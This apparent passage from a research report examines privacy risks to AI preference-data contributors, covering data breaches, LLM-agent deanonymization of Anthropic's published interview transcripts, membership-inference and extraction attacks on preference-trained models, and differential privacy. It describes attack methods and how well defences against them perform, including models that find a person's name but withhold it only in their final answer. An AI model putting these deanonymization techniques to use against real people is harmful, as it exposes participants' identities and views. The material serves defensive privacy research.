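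Meta paused its work with Mercor. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI continued its projects while investigating whether its training data had leaked. After Mercor published its findings, teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reported that Meta had ended the relationship following a security review. But Mercor (2026) announced on 25 June that all frontier labs had increased their work with it. Both statements could be true if Meta left after that date, or if Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab.

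In the same announcement, Mercor said that the attack affected the sensitive information of only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that it had no evidence of fraud using the data. It also said the impact on customers was very limited because many of them use their own platforms. The State of Indiana's *DB Year to Date Report 7 2026* (2026), an official list of breaches, lists 21,677 people as affected, which is about 0.4% of Mercor's experts and roughly half the number in the April complaint.

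The official number does not show how many people's opinions leaked. American states generally require a company to notify people when thieves take specific items, such as Social Security, driving licence or bank account numbers. Indiana's list does not include opinions, so a company could lose a million moral judgements with names attached and have no duty under that state's breach law to tell anyone. The GDPR is broader, requiring collectors to tell people about any breach of personal data likely to put them at high risk.

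Nobody has confirmed that the thieves took participants' judgements from Mercor. The confirmed loss is personal information about contractors, and the claims mainly concern identity records, interviews and code. Nolan also mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets. A customer that runs its own platform would normally store preference labels there, where someone who broke into Mercor could not reach them. The alleged screenshots could still reveal some of these judgements, because a screenshot taken while a contractor compares two answers may show the answers, the choice and the contractor's name.

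The size of the theft does not show whether labels were taken either, because they take up so little space that an attacker could have copied many of them without noticeably changing the total.

The breach has not visibly damaged Mercor's business. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, reports that investors valued the company at $20 billion in November, twice its value in October 2025. Fear of losing customers may therefore give suppliers little incentive to protect the people who work for them.

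### Leaks of opinions and survey answers

Other leaks have involved opinions more directly. In June 2017, Deep Root Analytics, a contractor for the US Republican Party, left voter files on Amazon's servers without a password. Chris Vickery, a researcher at the security company UpGuard, found the files, which covered about 198 million Americans, nearly everyone registered to vote. In one file, each person had a score from 0 to 1 on each of 46 points, including how likely they were to agree with Donald Trump's "America First" foreign policy. Deep Root took responsibility and traced the exposure to a change in its access settings about two weeks earlier.

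A model had estimated the scores, so most of these people had never answered the questions. An employer or a stalker who believed the estimates could still harm them. An UpGuard writer who looked up their own record found it remarkably accurate, though one person's impression is weak evidence. The file identified people by codes instead of names, but other files stored with it linked the codes to names and addresses.

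The myPersonality project at the University of Cambridge exposed Facebook users' personality test results. About six million users took its psychological questionnaires between 2007 and 2012, and nearly half agreed to share their data for research. The project gave access to more than 280 people at nearly 150 institutions. In May 2018 *New Scientist* reported that a working username and password had been on the code-sharing site GitHub for about four years, after students published them with the code for a course project. Anyone who found them could download personality scores for 3.1 million people. The records had no names, but some included age, location and Facebook posts. Personality scores are not moral judgements, but answers to a moral questionnaire would also have leaked if they had been shared this way.

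In June 2018, an attacker downloaded part of a backup from the survey company Typeform, which contained answers to forms that many organisations had created. The bank Monzo estimated that the breach affected about 20,000 people, and the London shop Fortnum & Mason reported about 23,000, including people who had voted in its food and drink awards. For most of these people, the attacker obtained only an email address. Typeform did not publish a total. Deleting old answers from the live system would not have protected participants if copies remained in the backup.

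*Business Insider* reported in June 2025 that Scale AI, the annotation company that owns Outlier, kept project documents, including its instructions, for customers such as Meta, Google and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. The reporters found 85 of these documents, totalling thousands of pages. Some listed workers' names and private email addresses, and marked people whom Scale suspected of cheating. Scale then stopped its staff from sharing documents publicly.

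The reported material included few, if any, of the workers' own judgements, but the leak still put value data at risk. Someone who knows the marking instructions can write false labels that look correct to a reviewer. Outsiders could also edit some of the documents, so an attacker might have changed the instructions that annotators followed, and so altered thousands of honest people's labels without submitting any.

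### Suppliers and their suppliers

A collector may not know every company that can reach its data. In October 2026 attackers broke into Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses. Inc. Russia traces the incident to a security failure at a cloud company that hosted some of Fireworks' development machines. A day later the attackers used the access they had gained there to enter Fireworks' own systems, where they took customers' datasets, billing information and AI models.

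One customer, Uber, notified 149,346 people that the thieves had taken personal data, including drivers' names, addresses and licence numbers. According to Dir.bg's *Хакери откраднаха личните данни и шофьорските книжки на близо 150 000 шофьори*, Uber had set up alerts for unauthorised access, but none went off because the attackers used Fireworks' valid credentials. Neither report mentions opinion data, but developers upload preference pairs to companies like Fireworks to train models, so the same kind of attack could expose those pairs.

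Text can also leak on its way to a model. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers stole prompts from three companies that run models for others. OpenRouter, which passes users' prompts to such companies, responded by removing 125 connections from its "zero data retention" option, which is for companies that promise not to keep prompts. A collector takes a similar risk when it sends participants' written reasons to an outside model for sorting. A promise to delete the text afterwards does not protect it from an attacker who copies it as it arrives.

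### Misuse by people with access

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained survey answers without breaking in. In 2014, about 270,000 people took a personality test through a Facebook app run by Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge. The app also collected data about their Facebook friends, and Facebook later estimated that this affected up to 87 million people. Kogan's company passed data to Cambridge Analytica's parent company, against Facebook's rules. The test answers made the friends' data more useful, because they let the consultancy build models to predict the personalities of people who had never taken the test.

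Employees can also work for a state. American prosecutors allege that in 2015 a Twitter engineer, Ali Alzabarah, looked up information for Saudi Arabia on more than 6,000 accounts, including those of government critics. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia and has not stood trial. In 2022 a jury convicted a former colleague, Ahmad Abouammo, of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. The critics' opinions were already public, but staff could see the email addresses and phone numbers behind the accounts. In a moral survey, an employee with both the answers and the key linking codes to participants could also identify dissidents.

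### Profiles kept by personal assistants

AI assistants that remember their users also collect their preferences. In February 2026 the security company Hudson Rock reported that malware had copied the files of one person's OpenClaw assistant. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and stores its instructions and memories as ordinary text files. The stolen files included access keys and a description of how the assistant should behave. Hudson Rock concluded that the malware was searching for sensitive files in general and did not target OpenClaw.

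A single victim shows that such a theft is possible, but not that it is common. Keeping profiles at home prevents one break-in from exposing millions of people, but leaves each user to protect their own copy, usually without professional help.

### Court orders and stored answers

The Belfast Project promised former paramilitaries more confidentiality than the law protected, and prosecutors later used interviews from the project. Boston College's contract with the project's director required that interviewees be guaranteed confidentiality "to the extent American law allows", but the agreement the interviewees signed left out this limit. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that the researchers had no right to block subpoenas for the interviews, even though they had promised secrecy. The following year the court reduced the number of interviews the college had to hand over under one subpoena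 from 85 to 11, because the others were not relevant to the investigation.

A court can also stop a collector from deleting data. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers, a judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. In November the judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that order in January 2026.

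The publishers wanted evidence of copying, not users' opinions, and court rules restricted who could read the sample. But the conversations came from people who had no part in the dispute, and chats about euthanasia or religion can reveal someone's views as clearly as a survey. If a lawsuit begins, a collector that planned to delete answers after 30 days may have to keep them for much longer, but a court cannot order it to hand over names it never recorded.

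### Comparing the causes

The table compares the Mercor breach with the four leaks of opinion or annotation data. The supplier column includes outside researchers who received data.

| Case | Supplier's role | Settings or passwords | Keeping too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Root, 2017 | Held the party's voter data | Left storage open | Kept the key with the coded scores |
| myPersonality, 2018 | Outside researchers had access | Students published a password | Still shared data six years after collection ended |
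| Typeform, 2018 | Held answers for many organisations | Not disclosed | Old answers remained in a backup |
| Scale AI, 2025 | Held customers' project files | Anyone with a link could read them | Listed workers' private emails in shared files |
| Mercor, 2026 | Used LiteLLM and worked for AI developers | Malicious code stole credentials | Alleged store of interviews and identity documents |

Suppliers or outside recipients were involved in all five cases, and bad settings or careless handling of passwords caused at least three. Keeping too much data increased the possible harm, though it did not cause any of the leaks. The myPersonality case is the clearest example, because deleting or locking away the data after the research ended would have made the published password useless. The evidence that Mercor kept too much is weaker, since the description of what it stored comes largely from attackers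 and plaintiffs. Mercor may also have needed some identity records to pay people and prevent fraud.

Five cases cannot show how often each cause occurs. Suppliers played a part in all five, but even in a random sample, that result would be statistically compatible with suppliers playing a part in only 48% of all leaks. Large data collections often depend on suppliers, so suppliers would appear in many leaks even if they were no less careful than the collectors. The cases are also far from a random sample, because researchers can find open storage by searching the internet and journalists are more likely to report on well-known companies. An employee who reads one participant's answers is much less likely to be discovered, so the absence of such a case from the table is weak evidence that it is rare.

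## Identifying participants from released data and trained models

Collectors usually delete names before they publish value data, but the remaining answers can still form a pattern unique to one participant. Someone who knows part of that pattern from another source can find the participant's other answers. Written answers reveal more, because language models can now compare them with public web content. A model trained on value data can also reveal which records it was trained on, but rarely whose they were.

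### How many answers it takes

One bit of information halves the number of people a record could belong to. Singling out one of the survey's 10,000 participants takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. A yes-or-no question that splits the participants evenly gives one bit, so 14 such questions could be enough if the answers are independent. They allow 2¹⁴ = 16,384 patterns of answers, though some participants would still share a pattern by chance. About 54% would have a unique pattern after 14 questions, and 99% after 20.

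Real questions supply less. The assisted-dying question, which split 70 to 30, gives 0.88 bits on average. Answers also go together, since someone who would allow abortion is more likely to allow assisted dying. Suppose a person's earlier answers let an observer predict the next one correctly 90% of the time. Each answer after the first then adds only

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

and it takes 28 questions to reach 13.3 bits.

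The survey has 50 questions, so most participants would still have a unique set of answers, but those with unusual combinations of views are far more exposed than others. In this example, a participant who gives the predictable answer every time shares her set of answers with about 29 others, while one who departs from the prediction ten times almost certainly shares hers with nobody.

To put a name to a unique record, an attacker must already know some of the person's answers, perhaps from talking to her at work or reading her forum posts. A colleague who knew her views on 28 questions could probably find her row, then read her other 22 answers and her written reasons. The traits that collectors record for quotas make this easier. If gender, age band and region divide the participants into 40 equal groups, and are unrelated to the answers, the colleague needs about 16 known answers instead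 of 28.

The classic demonstration used the ratings of 500,000 Netflix subscribers, which the company had published without names for a competition to improve its film recommendations. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that someone who knew a little about a subscriber's viewing could easily find that person's record. Eight ratings with dates accurate to within two weeks singled out 99% of records, even if two of the ratings were wrong. The researchers then used public reviews on the Internet Movie Database to find the Netflix records of known users, which revealed their apparent political preferences.

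A film rating can be more identifying than a survey answer, because very few people have rated an obscure film, whereas everyone in the survey answers the same 50 questions. Polis data are closer to the Netflix case, because participants vote on different statements and the exported file gives the time of each vote. If 10,000 people took part at a steady rate over two weeks, anyone who knew the hour in which a colleague voted could narrow the search to about 30 records without knowing any of the colleague's opinions.

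### Three searches of one interview dataset

Matching of this kind used to need structured data or hours of an investigator's time for each person. Three studies tested whether language models change that, using interview transcripts that Anthropic published in December 2025 with some identifying details removed. The transcripts come from 1,000 members of the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs.

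*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) studied the scientists' interviews. The AI interviewer had asked each scientist to describe a recent research project from first idea to final output, and a detailed description can identify a single publication. A language model picked out 24 interviews that mentioned published work. For each one, a model with web search proposed publications and rated its confidence, which took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Seven interviews had a match with the highest confidence rating. Li compared the methods, results, timing and team composition in each of these interviews with the matched publication, and accepted six of the matches. The seventh project was probably still under review.

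Of the six interviews linked to publications, some were linked to theses, which have one author and so identify the interviewee. A paper with five authors leaves five candidates, although other details in the interview may narrow them down.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the scientists in 33 interviews about their past research. Their system named 11 and left the other 22 unnamed. The researchers rejected two of the names because the transcript contradicted the person's academic record. Counting the other nine as correct gives a precision, or share of names that were right, of 82%. The researchers call the true rate uncertain because they had no list of participants to check against. The sample is also so small that, even if they judged all 11 names correctly, the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from about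 52% to 95%.

In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) searched for the participants in all 1,250 interviews. Their first search produced a confident answer for 124, but 60 of these answers pointed to Anthropic's dataset on the web and three to a business. The other 61 named a person. Since a repeated search can produce a different name, the researchers ran up to four searches per interview and accepted a match only if the same person came up at least three times, at least twice with high confidence. They also retried the 60 interviews that had led back to the dataset and added one from a separate search. In total, 43 matches passed.

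| Study | Interviews searched | Matches | Share of those searched | Share of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 scientists who mentioned published work | 6 | 25% | 4.8% of 125 scientists |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 | 27% | 7.2% of 125 scientists |
| Wen and Li | Everyone | 43 | 3.4% | 3.4% of 1,250 professionals |

Most of the gap between 25% and 3.4% comes from which interviews the studies used. Two of the studies excluded scientists whose interviews contained little to search for, while Wen and Li included everyone. Scientists make up only a tenth of the full dataset, and Wen and Li confirmed a higher share of them than of the other groups because journals and universities put so much of their work online. Only three of the 43 matches were creative professionals.

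The standards of proof differ too. Li relied on a person's judgement of whether the details fitted, as did Lermen and colleagues. Wen and Li relied mainly on repetition, which removes lucky guesses but not an error that a model makes every time. None of the three could confirm a match against a list of the real participants, so the counts are best estimates, and some of the names may belong to people who never took part.

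The interviews were about AI at work, but they contain judgements that could harm the people who made them. According to Li, some scientists criticised colleagues, doubted their own technical skills or described uses of AI that an employer or journal might forbid. A wrong match can also do harm, because it attributes these statements to someone who didn't make them.

Li told Anthropic about the findings a day after the release, and suggested taking the file down and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to publication of the raw transcripts and had been warned not to share identifying details if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described its redactions as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description but had done nothing further by 8 January 2026. Li points out that the interviewer had also assured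 the general workforce group that nothing they said would be "personally attributed" to them. A participant could reasonably have taken that as a promise of anonymity, even after agreeing to publication.

Anthropic says it may publish responses from interviews since March 2026 with identifying details removed, in line with any applicable choices participants make during the session. Letting participants choose is an improvement, but to choose sensibly they need to know how little removing these details may protect them.

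### Tests with known answers

To measure how often these searches are right, researchers need cases where they already know who the person is. Lermen and colleagues took 987 people whose accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then tried to find each person's account among about 89,000. When tuned so that 99% of its matches were right, their system found 45.1% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for a version of the Netflix method. People who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to find than people who want to stay anonymous, so the real success rate may be much lower.

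Another of their tests used only opinions about films, which are closer to value data. The researchers split the comments of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles, one from a large film forum and one from smaller ones, and tried to match each user's two profiles. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had discussed one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more.

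Most survey participants may have no public account to match. Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one profile in 10,000 had a match, their system could find 9% of the matches with 90% precision. Their test, which included only 5,000 profiles without a match, is too small to support this estimate. Even if the system named nobody wrongly among them, the true rate of false matches could be as high as 3 in 5,000. Among a million profiles with 100 real matches, an attacker would then correctly identify nine people and could wrongly name up to 600.

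Wen and Li instead used invented interviews. They chose 822 real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names and linked to a web page about themselves. A language model collected facts from those pages and wrote an interview with each person about AI at work, hinting at the facts without stating names. Wen and Li then had 15 combinations of model and settings try to identify the interviewees. The five best were right 47% to 48% of the time.

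Without web search, three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, identified 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training. A collector therefore cannot rely on search engines to block such attacks. Success varied widely by occupation. On average, the attackers confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, who share their film credits with large casts.

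Wen and Li tested defences using 12 attackers and 143 of the interviews. The table shows how often the average attacker still named the right person.

| Defence | Characters changed | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Mask names of people, places and organisations | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Mask names and paraphrase the text | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Delete passages that a model predicts are identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% |
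| Replace personal details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |
| Instruct the attacker's model to protect privacy | 0% | 21.6% |

After the researchers masked names, at least one attacker still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. This figure matters more than the average across attackers because a real attacker can try several models. The researchers sampled only interviews in which at least one attacker had already identified the person, so the figure does not apply to interviewees in general. Masking fails because ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and its dates, identify people without naming anything.

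False details worked better but stopped all 12 attackers on only 44 of the 143 interviews. Some models treated a detail that contradicted the rest as a transcription error and still gave the right name.

The privacy instruction lowered the average the most, but it mainly changed what the models wrote in their final answers. Correct identifications fell by 71%, while the share of cases where the search results included the person's name fell by only 43%, from 76.6% to 43.8%. One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, never gave the right name under this instruction, yet its searches found the name in 62% of interviews. When models withheld a name, 58% of their answers still described the person's job, institution or other distinguishing details. A collector cannot impose this defence. The company that runs a model can add the instruction, but an attacker can use an open-weight model without it.

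These results are weak evidence of how many ordinary participants an attacker could find. All 822 people had chosen to be public, and many were journalists, film-makers or company founders. A retired bus driver who explains her views on euthanasia may have no web page for a search to find. The invented interviews also took their facts from the same kind of web pages that the attackers searched, so the two were bound to match. Human judges could not tell the invented interviews from real ones, but this only tests whether the conversation sounds natural. The interviews may still give away an unrealistic amount about the person.

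An annotator's family and neighbours might still recognise her. If she writes that she watched her father die slowly, and mentions the town and the year, a relative could probably identify her from details that would tell a stranger very little. None of these studies tested attackers who already knew the participant.

### Testing whether a model trained on a record

A collector may keep its data private and release only a model trained on them. An attacker can then try *membership inference*, which means working out from the model whether a given record was in its training data. The attacker already has the record and looks for signs that training on it changed how the model handles it.

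Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed such a test for preference pairs. It compares the trained model with the model from which training started. For each of the two answers, the attacker divides its probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting one, and then calculates

ratio for the preferred answer − ratio for the rejected answer.

A large difference suggests that the pair was in the training data. The attacker needs both models' probabilities, which are available for many open models but usually not for commercial chatbots.

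The researchers report the chance that a random training pair scores higher than a random pair from outside the data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. They trained Mistral 7B, an open model, on answers ranked by user votes on the question site Stack Exchange. The test scored 0.93 after DPO and 0.52 after RLHF with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

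DPO probably leaks more because it trains the chatbot directly on the recorded answers, whereas in RLHF only the reward model learns directly from them. Feng and colleagues also prove, under strong simplifying assumptions, that DPO leaks at least as much as PPO. RLHF's lower leakage applies only to the chatbot, so a collector may still expose the pairs if it publishes its reward model or someone steals it.

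The leak also depends on the task. On pairs of film reviews, where the preferred review was the more positive one, the test scored only 0.56 against Mistral 7B after DPO and 0.50 against another model of similar size, but 0.77 against GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. Large models can already tell a positive review from a negative one, so learning this preference requires little memorisation of particular pairs. Moral judgements on which people disagree may be more like the Stack Exchange answers, because they are harder for a model to predict, but the study did not test this.

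Even a test that scores 0.93 can produce mostly false alarms when few of the records it checks were in the training data, as in the earlier example of a religious minority. If 100 of 10,000 records were in the training data, the test might correctly flag 79 of them and wrongly flag 990 others.

A stronger test is LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, which trains many comparison models, some with a given record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that it can succeed against models in their first, general stage of training, but has limited success under typical conditions. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concludes that earlier work overstated its power. When developers prevent a model from fitting its training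 data too closely, and most candidate records were never in the data, far more of the records it flags are false positives. The scores are still useful for ranking records by risk, so the test suits a developer checking its own model better than someone trying to prove that a particular record was in the training data.

In 2026, *Auditing Preference-Based Post-Training of LLMs via Strong Membership Inference Attacks* introduced LiRA-J, a version of the LiRA membership inference attack for preference data. The attack revealed privacy risks in preference training across a range of datasets and model families. The score of 0.52 for RLHF therefore needs caution, because it shows that the tests Feng and colleagues tried did not work, but RLHF may still leak information. A developer should test its own model with an attack designed for preference pairs before assuming that RLHF protects its participants.

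### Learning the choice, the text or the person

In value data, the sensitive information is often a participant's choice rather than the text. In the survey of 10,000, everyone knows the question and the two answers, and an attacker wants to know which answer a participant preferred. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a trained model helps an attacker guess this. Counting correct guesses would exaggerate the leak, because someone who knows that 70% of people favour assisted dying can guess right 70% of the time without the model. The paper therefore measured how much training improved guesses on answer pairs in the training data, and subtracted the improvement on pairs outside it.

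After ordinary DPO, the attacker's remaining advantage was 7 to 10 percentage points on three datasets. Training methods that add random noise to protect the choices cut it to under 1 point. With a 10-point advantage, an attacker would learn little about one choice but could learn more by combining many choices by the same person, as the earlier euthanasia example showed.

Participants are also better protected when many people answer the same question. All 10,000 participants in the survey label the same 50 pairs, so a membership test could show at most that the collector used a particular pair. One participant's label changes the model far too little for an outsider to notice. People lack this protection when only one person labels a pair, as can happen in Community Alignment or with a thumbs-up on a private conversation.

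Extraction goes further than membership inference, because the attacker gets text out of a model without already having it. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, prompted the open model OLMo 2 with only the markers that open a user's turn. They generated a million samples this way and compared them with the 939,000 examples used to fine-tune the model. Some samples were nearly identical to a training example, differing only in a few numbers or words. A standard comparison of spelling missed most of these, and the researchers estimate that such comparisons undercount extraction at least tenfold. A model trained by reinforcement learning also reproduced some of its training questions word for word.

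The extracted material included maths problems and other exercises, which reveal nothing about anyone's values. OLMo 2 was also trained with DPO on 378,000 preference pairs, but the researchers did not try to extract these pairs, so the study does not show that an attacker can recover people's choices. The researchers could recognise the copies because they had the training data. An outsider would not know which samples were copies and which the model had made up. The attack also does not work directly on closed models, because their users cannot control the opening markers.

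Even a successful attack of this kind identifies a record, not a person. If a membership test shows that a developer trained on a certain conversation, the attacker can tell whose it was only if the text says so or the attacker already knew. In that last case, membership can itself reveal something new about the person. For example, if a dataset contains only answers from people who have left a religious community, showing that it includes someone's known answer reveals that she left.

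An attacker could also combine the methods by extracting a participant's written reasons from a model and then searching the web to identify the participant. Feng, Jiang, Barbero and their colleagues each tested records but did not try to find the people behind them. The evidence so far therefore suggests that a published transcript is much more dangerous to participants than a model trained on it.

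### What a collector can safely release

Withholding the individual answers is the surest protection, and the only one that better models cannot weaken later. On the 143 invented interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini with web search identified 42.0% of people. GPT-5.6 Terra, released about 15 months later, identified 95.1% at a high reasoning setting. New web content can also help attackers. Li warns that scientists who described unpublished work will become easier to identify once their papers appear. A collector cannot recall a file that others have copied, so it has to consider future attackers too.

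But secrecy limits research. Outsiders who have Anthropic's transcripts can check whether the themes that its AI tools found are really there, and can ask questions that the collector did not think of or did not want to ask. If a company publishes only its own summary of what thousands of people value, readers must trust that the summary is fair.

Restricted access keeps some of this benefit. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each study about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The outside researchers had about 60 days to analyse the results and never received raw transcripts or anything identifying users. Withholding the transcripts prevents researchers from leaking them, but also from reading a conversation to check whether the automated analysis misunderstood it. Giving approved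 researchers the transcripts would solve that problem but create more copies to protect, and the myPersonality leak began with this kind of access.

Rewriting the text allows wider release but can damage what researchers want to study. Adding false details was one of the more effective defences in Wen and Li's tests, but it makes the data inaccurate. Deleting identifying passages adds nothing false, but in a moral survey those passages often contain the reason for the answer. If the mention of her father's death is deleted, the annotator's view on euthanasia is left unexplained. Paraphrasing can keep the reason but loses the person's own wording, which matters to anyone studying how people argue.

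A collector can often avoid this choice by breaking the links between answers. It could publish the total for each of the 50 questions and, separately, a shuffled list of written reasons that have been checked for personal details. An attacker who recognised one paragraph would then learn nothing about the author's other answers. Researchers could no longer study which views go together, so the collector might allow that analysis under restricted access. Totals for very small groups can still expose someone, which formal methods address by adding noise.

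Another option is to train on artificial preference pairs that have similar properties to the real ones. Gao and Yang ran the test by Feng and colleagues on 1,000 records from the training data and 1,000 from outside it. The results were close to guessing for models trained on their artificial pairs, which they also generated with formal privacy protection. Adding noise while training on the real pairs did not protect the records well enough.

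Before releasing any text, a collector can test its own data by trying to identify the participants. It knows who they are, so it can count correct and false identifications exactly, which none of the outside studies of Anthropic's interviews could do. It should use several models, because each may identify people that the others miss. It should run them on its own computers to avoid sending the transcripts to another company. If the test identifies even a few people, the collector can remove their interviews or ask them again for consent. If the test identifies nobody, that is evidence only about the models and web pages available at the time.

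## Differential privacy, and how its noise helps manipulators

Deleting names and masking details protects participants only from the attacks a collector has thought of. *Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a collector publishes, and it holds whatever an attacker already knows. Collectors achieve it by adding random noise. But if participants' own devices add the noise, a dishonest participant can leave it out, which gives her message several times its normal influence.

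### The definition

Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S).

Many methods use a looser version that adds a very small number, δ, to the right-hand side to allow for rare cases where the limit fails.

The same factor limits what an observer can learn about one record. The published result can multiply or divide her prior odds that a participant answered yes by at most e^ε. If she starts at 50%, she can reach at most 52.5% when ε is 0.1, 62% when it is 0.5, 73% when it is 1, 95% when it is 3, and just over 99.9% when it is 8. A real attack may achieve much less than the limit allows, but an ε of 8 guarantees participants very little privacy.

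The guarantee also leaves general patterns visible. If a survey shows that nearly all members of a small church oppose assisted dying, an observer can guess the view of a member who never took part.

### Randomised response

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed *randomised response* in 1965 to help people answer embarrassing questions honestly. In its modern form, a participant's device sends her true yes-or-no answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 0.5, it sends the true answer 62% of the time.

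A single message then reveals little about its sender. In the survey of 10,000, where 70% favour assisted dying, a yes raises the probability that the sender favours it from 70% to 79%. A no lowers it to 59%, so even a participant whose device sent no probably answered yes.

The collector can still estimate the total. With 7,000 true yes answers, about 5,490 messages will be yes, so the noise shrinks the distance from an even split from 20 points to 4.9. The collector reverses this by multiplying the distance by

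c = (e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1),

which is 4.08 at ε = 0.5, and recovers 70%.

Multiplying by c also magnifies chance variation, raising the standard error (the typical random error) from 0.46 to 2.0 percentage points. In *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) describe the same loss in preference training as a smaller effective sample, n/c² instead of n. By that measure, 10,000 randomised labels carry about as much information as 600 ordinary ones at ε = 0.5, and only 25 at ε = 0.1. They also prove that, under the standard model of preferences, no training method can do much better with labels randomised this way.

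### What the guarantee covers

A value of ε is hard to interpret unless the collector specifies what counts as one record. Many methods for preference data protect only the label, which suits the survey's fixed questions but not prompts that users write themselves. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, give an invented example in which a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area describes having early-onset Parkinson's disease and asks about changing medication. Randomising the label would hide which answer the engineer preferred, but not the diagnosis. Written reasons can also undo the label's protection, since they may state the original answer that the user's device randomised.

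A stronger guarantee covers the whole record, including the prompt, the answers and the label. A device can randomly flip a yes or no, but it cannot do the same to a paragraph, so developers usually protect text during training. The standard method, DP-SGD, limits how far each record can move the model at each step and adds noise to the combined update. It protects people from those who see the trained model, but not from anyone who can read the stored text.

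The strongest guarantee covers everything one person contributed. The privacy losses from separate answers add up, so a survey with ε = 0.5 for each of 50 answers guarantees only ε = 25 for the participant. At that level the odds could change by a factor of 72 billion, which is no protection. To guarantee 0.5 for the whole person, the collector could give each answer a fiftieth of the budget, or 0.01, but then c is 200 and the standard error is 100 percentage points, so the results are worthless. Asking each participant one randomly chosen question at the full 0.5 would be better, but with only 200 people per question the standard error would still be about 14 points.

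### Who adds the noise

In *local* differential privacy, each participant's device adds noise before sending anything, as in randomised response. In *central* differential privacy, the collector receives the true answers and adds noise only to what it publishes.

Central noise reduces accuracy far less than randomised response does. One participant can change the number of yes answers by at most one, so the collector can protect that total by adding a random number with a standard deviation of √2/ε. At ε = 0.5 this is about 2.8 people, or 0.03 percentage points, compared with 2 points for randomised response. The collector could publish all 50 totals, keeping each person's overall ε at 0.5, by adding noise of about 1.4 points to each total.

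Local privacy has a different advantage because the collector never holds the true answers. A thief who copies the database, an employee who searches it or a court that demands it gets only randomised messages. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) reports that Google has used local privacy to gather browser home pages, Apple to find popular emoji and Microsoft to measure the use of applications. Companies with so many users can still get useful estimates after losing most of their effective sample, but a survey of 10,000 people is too small for that.

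### Training on private preferences

Preference training can use noise more economically than DP-SGD does. As an earlier section explained, reversing a label changes the push it gives a model by one unit, whatever the model predicted. In DPO, call the push from the true label ψ, a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the model disagrees with the label. The reversed label would give ψ − 1. PrivDPO, the method of Jiang and colleagues, replaces ψ with

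- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), or
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), otherwise.

The average is still ψ, so the errors tend to cancel over many pairs. The noise also affects only the direction in which the label can move the model, while DP-SGD disturbs every parameter it trains.

Jiang and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on HH, the public dataset of comparisons described earlier. At ε = 1, the model agreed with the human label on 63.6% of test pairs, compared with 64.8% without privacy. At ε = 0.5, agreement fell to 59.4%. DP-SGD protects the text as well as the label, but it reached only about 55% at ε = 16, a far weaker privacy guarantee, and took six times as long as ordinary DPO.

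PrivDPO also beat randomised response, which scored 60.3% at ε = 1, but the researchers trained the randomised-response model on the flipped labels without correcting for the flips. If a developer builds the correction by c into the training formula, randomised response produces exactly the two values listed above, with the same probabilities. The improvement therefore comes from the correction, and a developer could get it from labels that participants' devices had already randomised. Where the noise is added doesn't affect accuracy here, but it matters a great deal once some participants cheat.

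PrivDPO's guarantee covers one label and one pass through the data. A second pass doubles ε. If the guarantee is meant to cover a person rather than just one label, a second label from that person also doubles ε.

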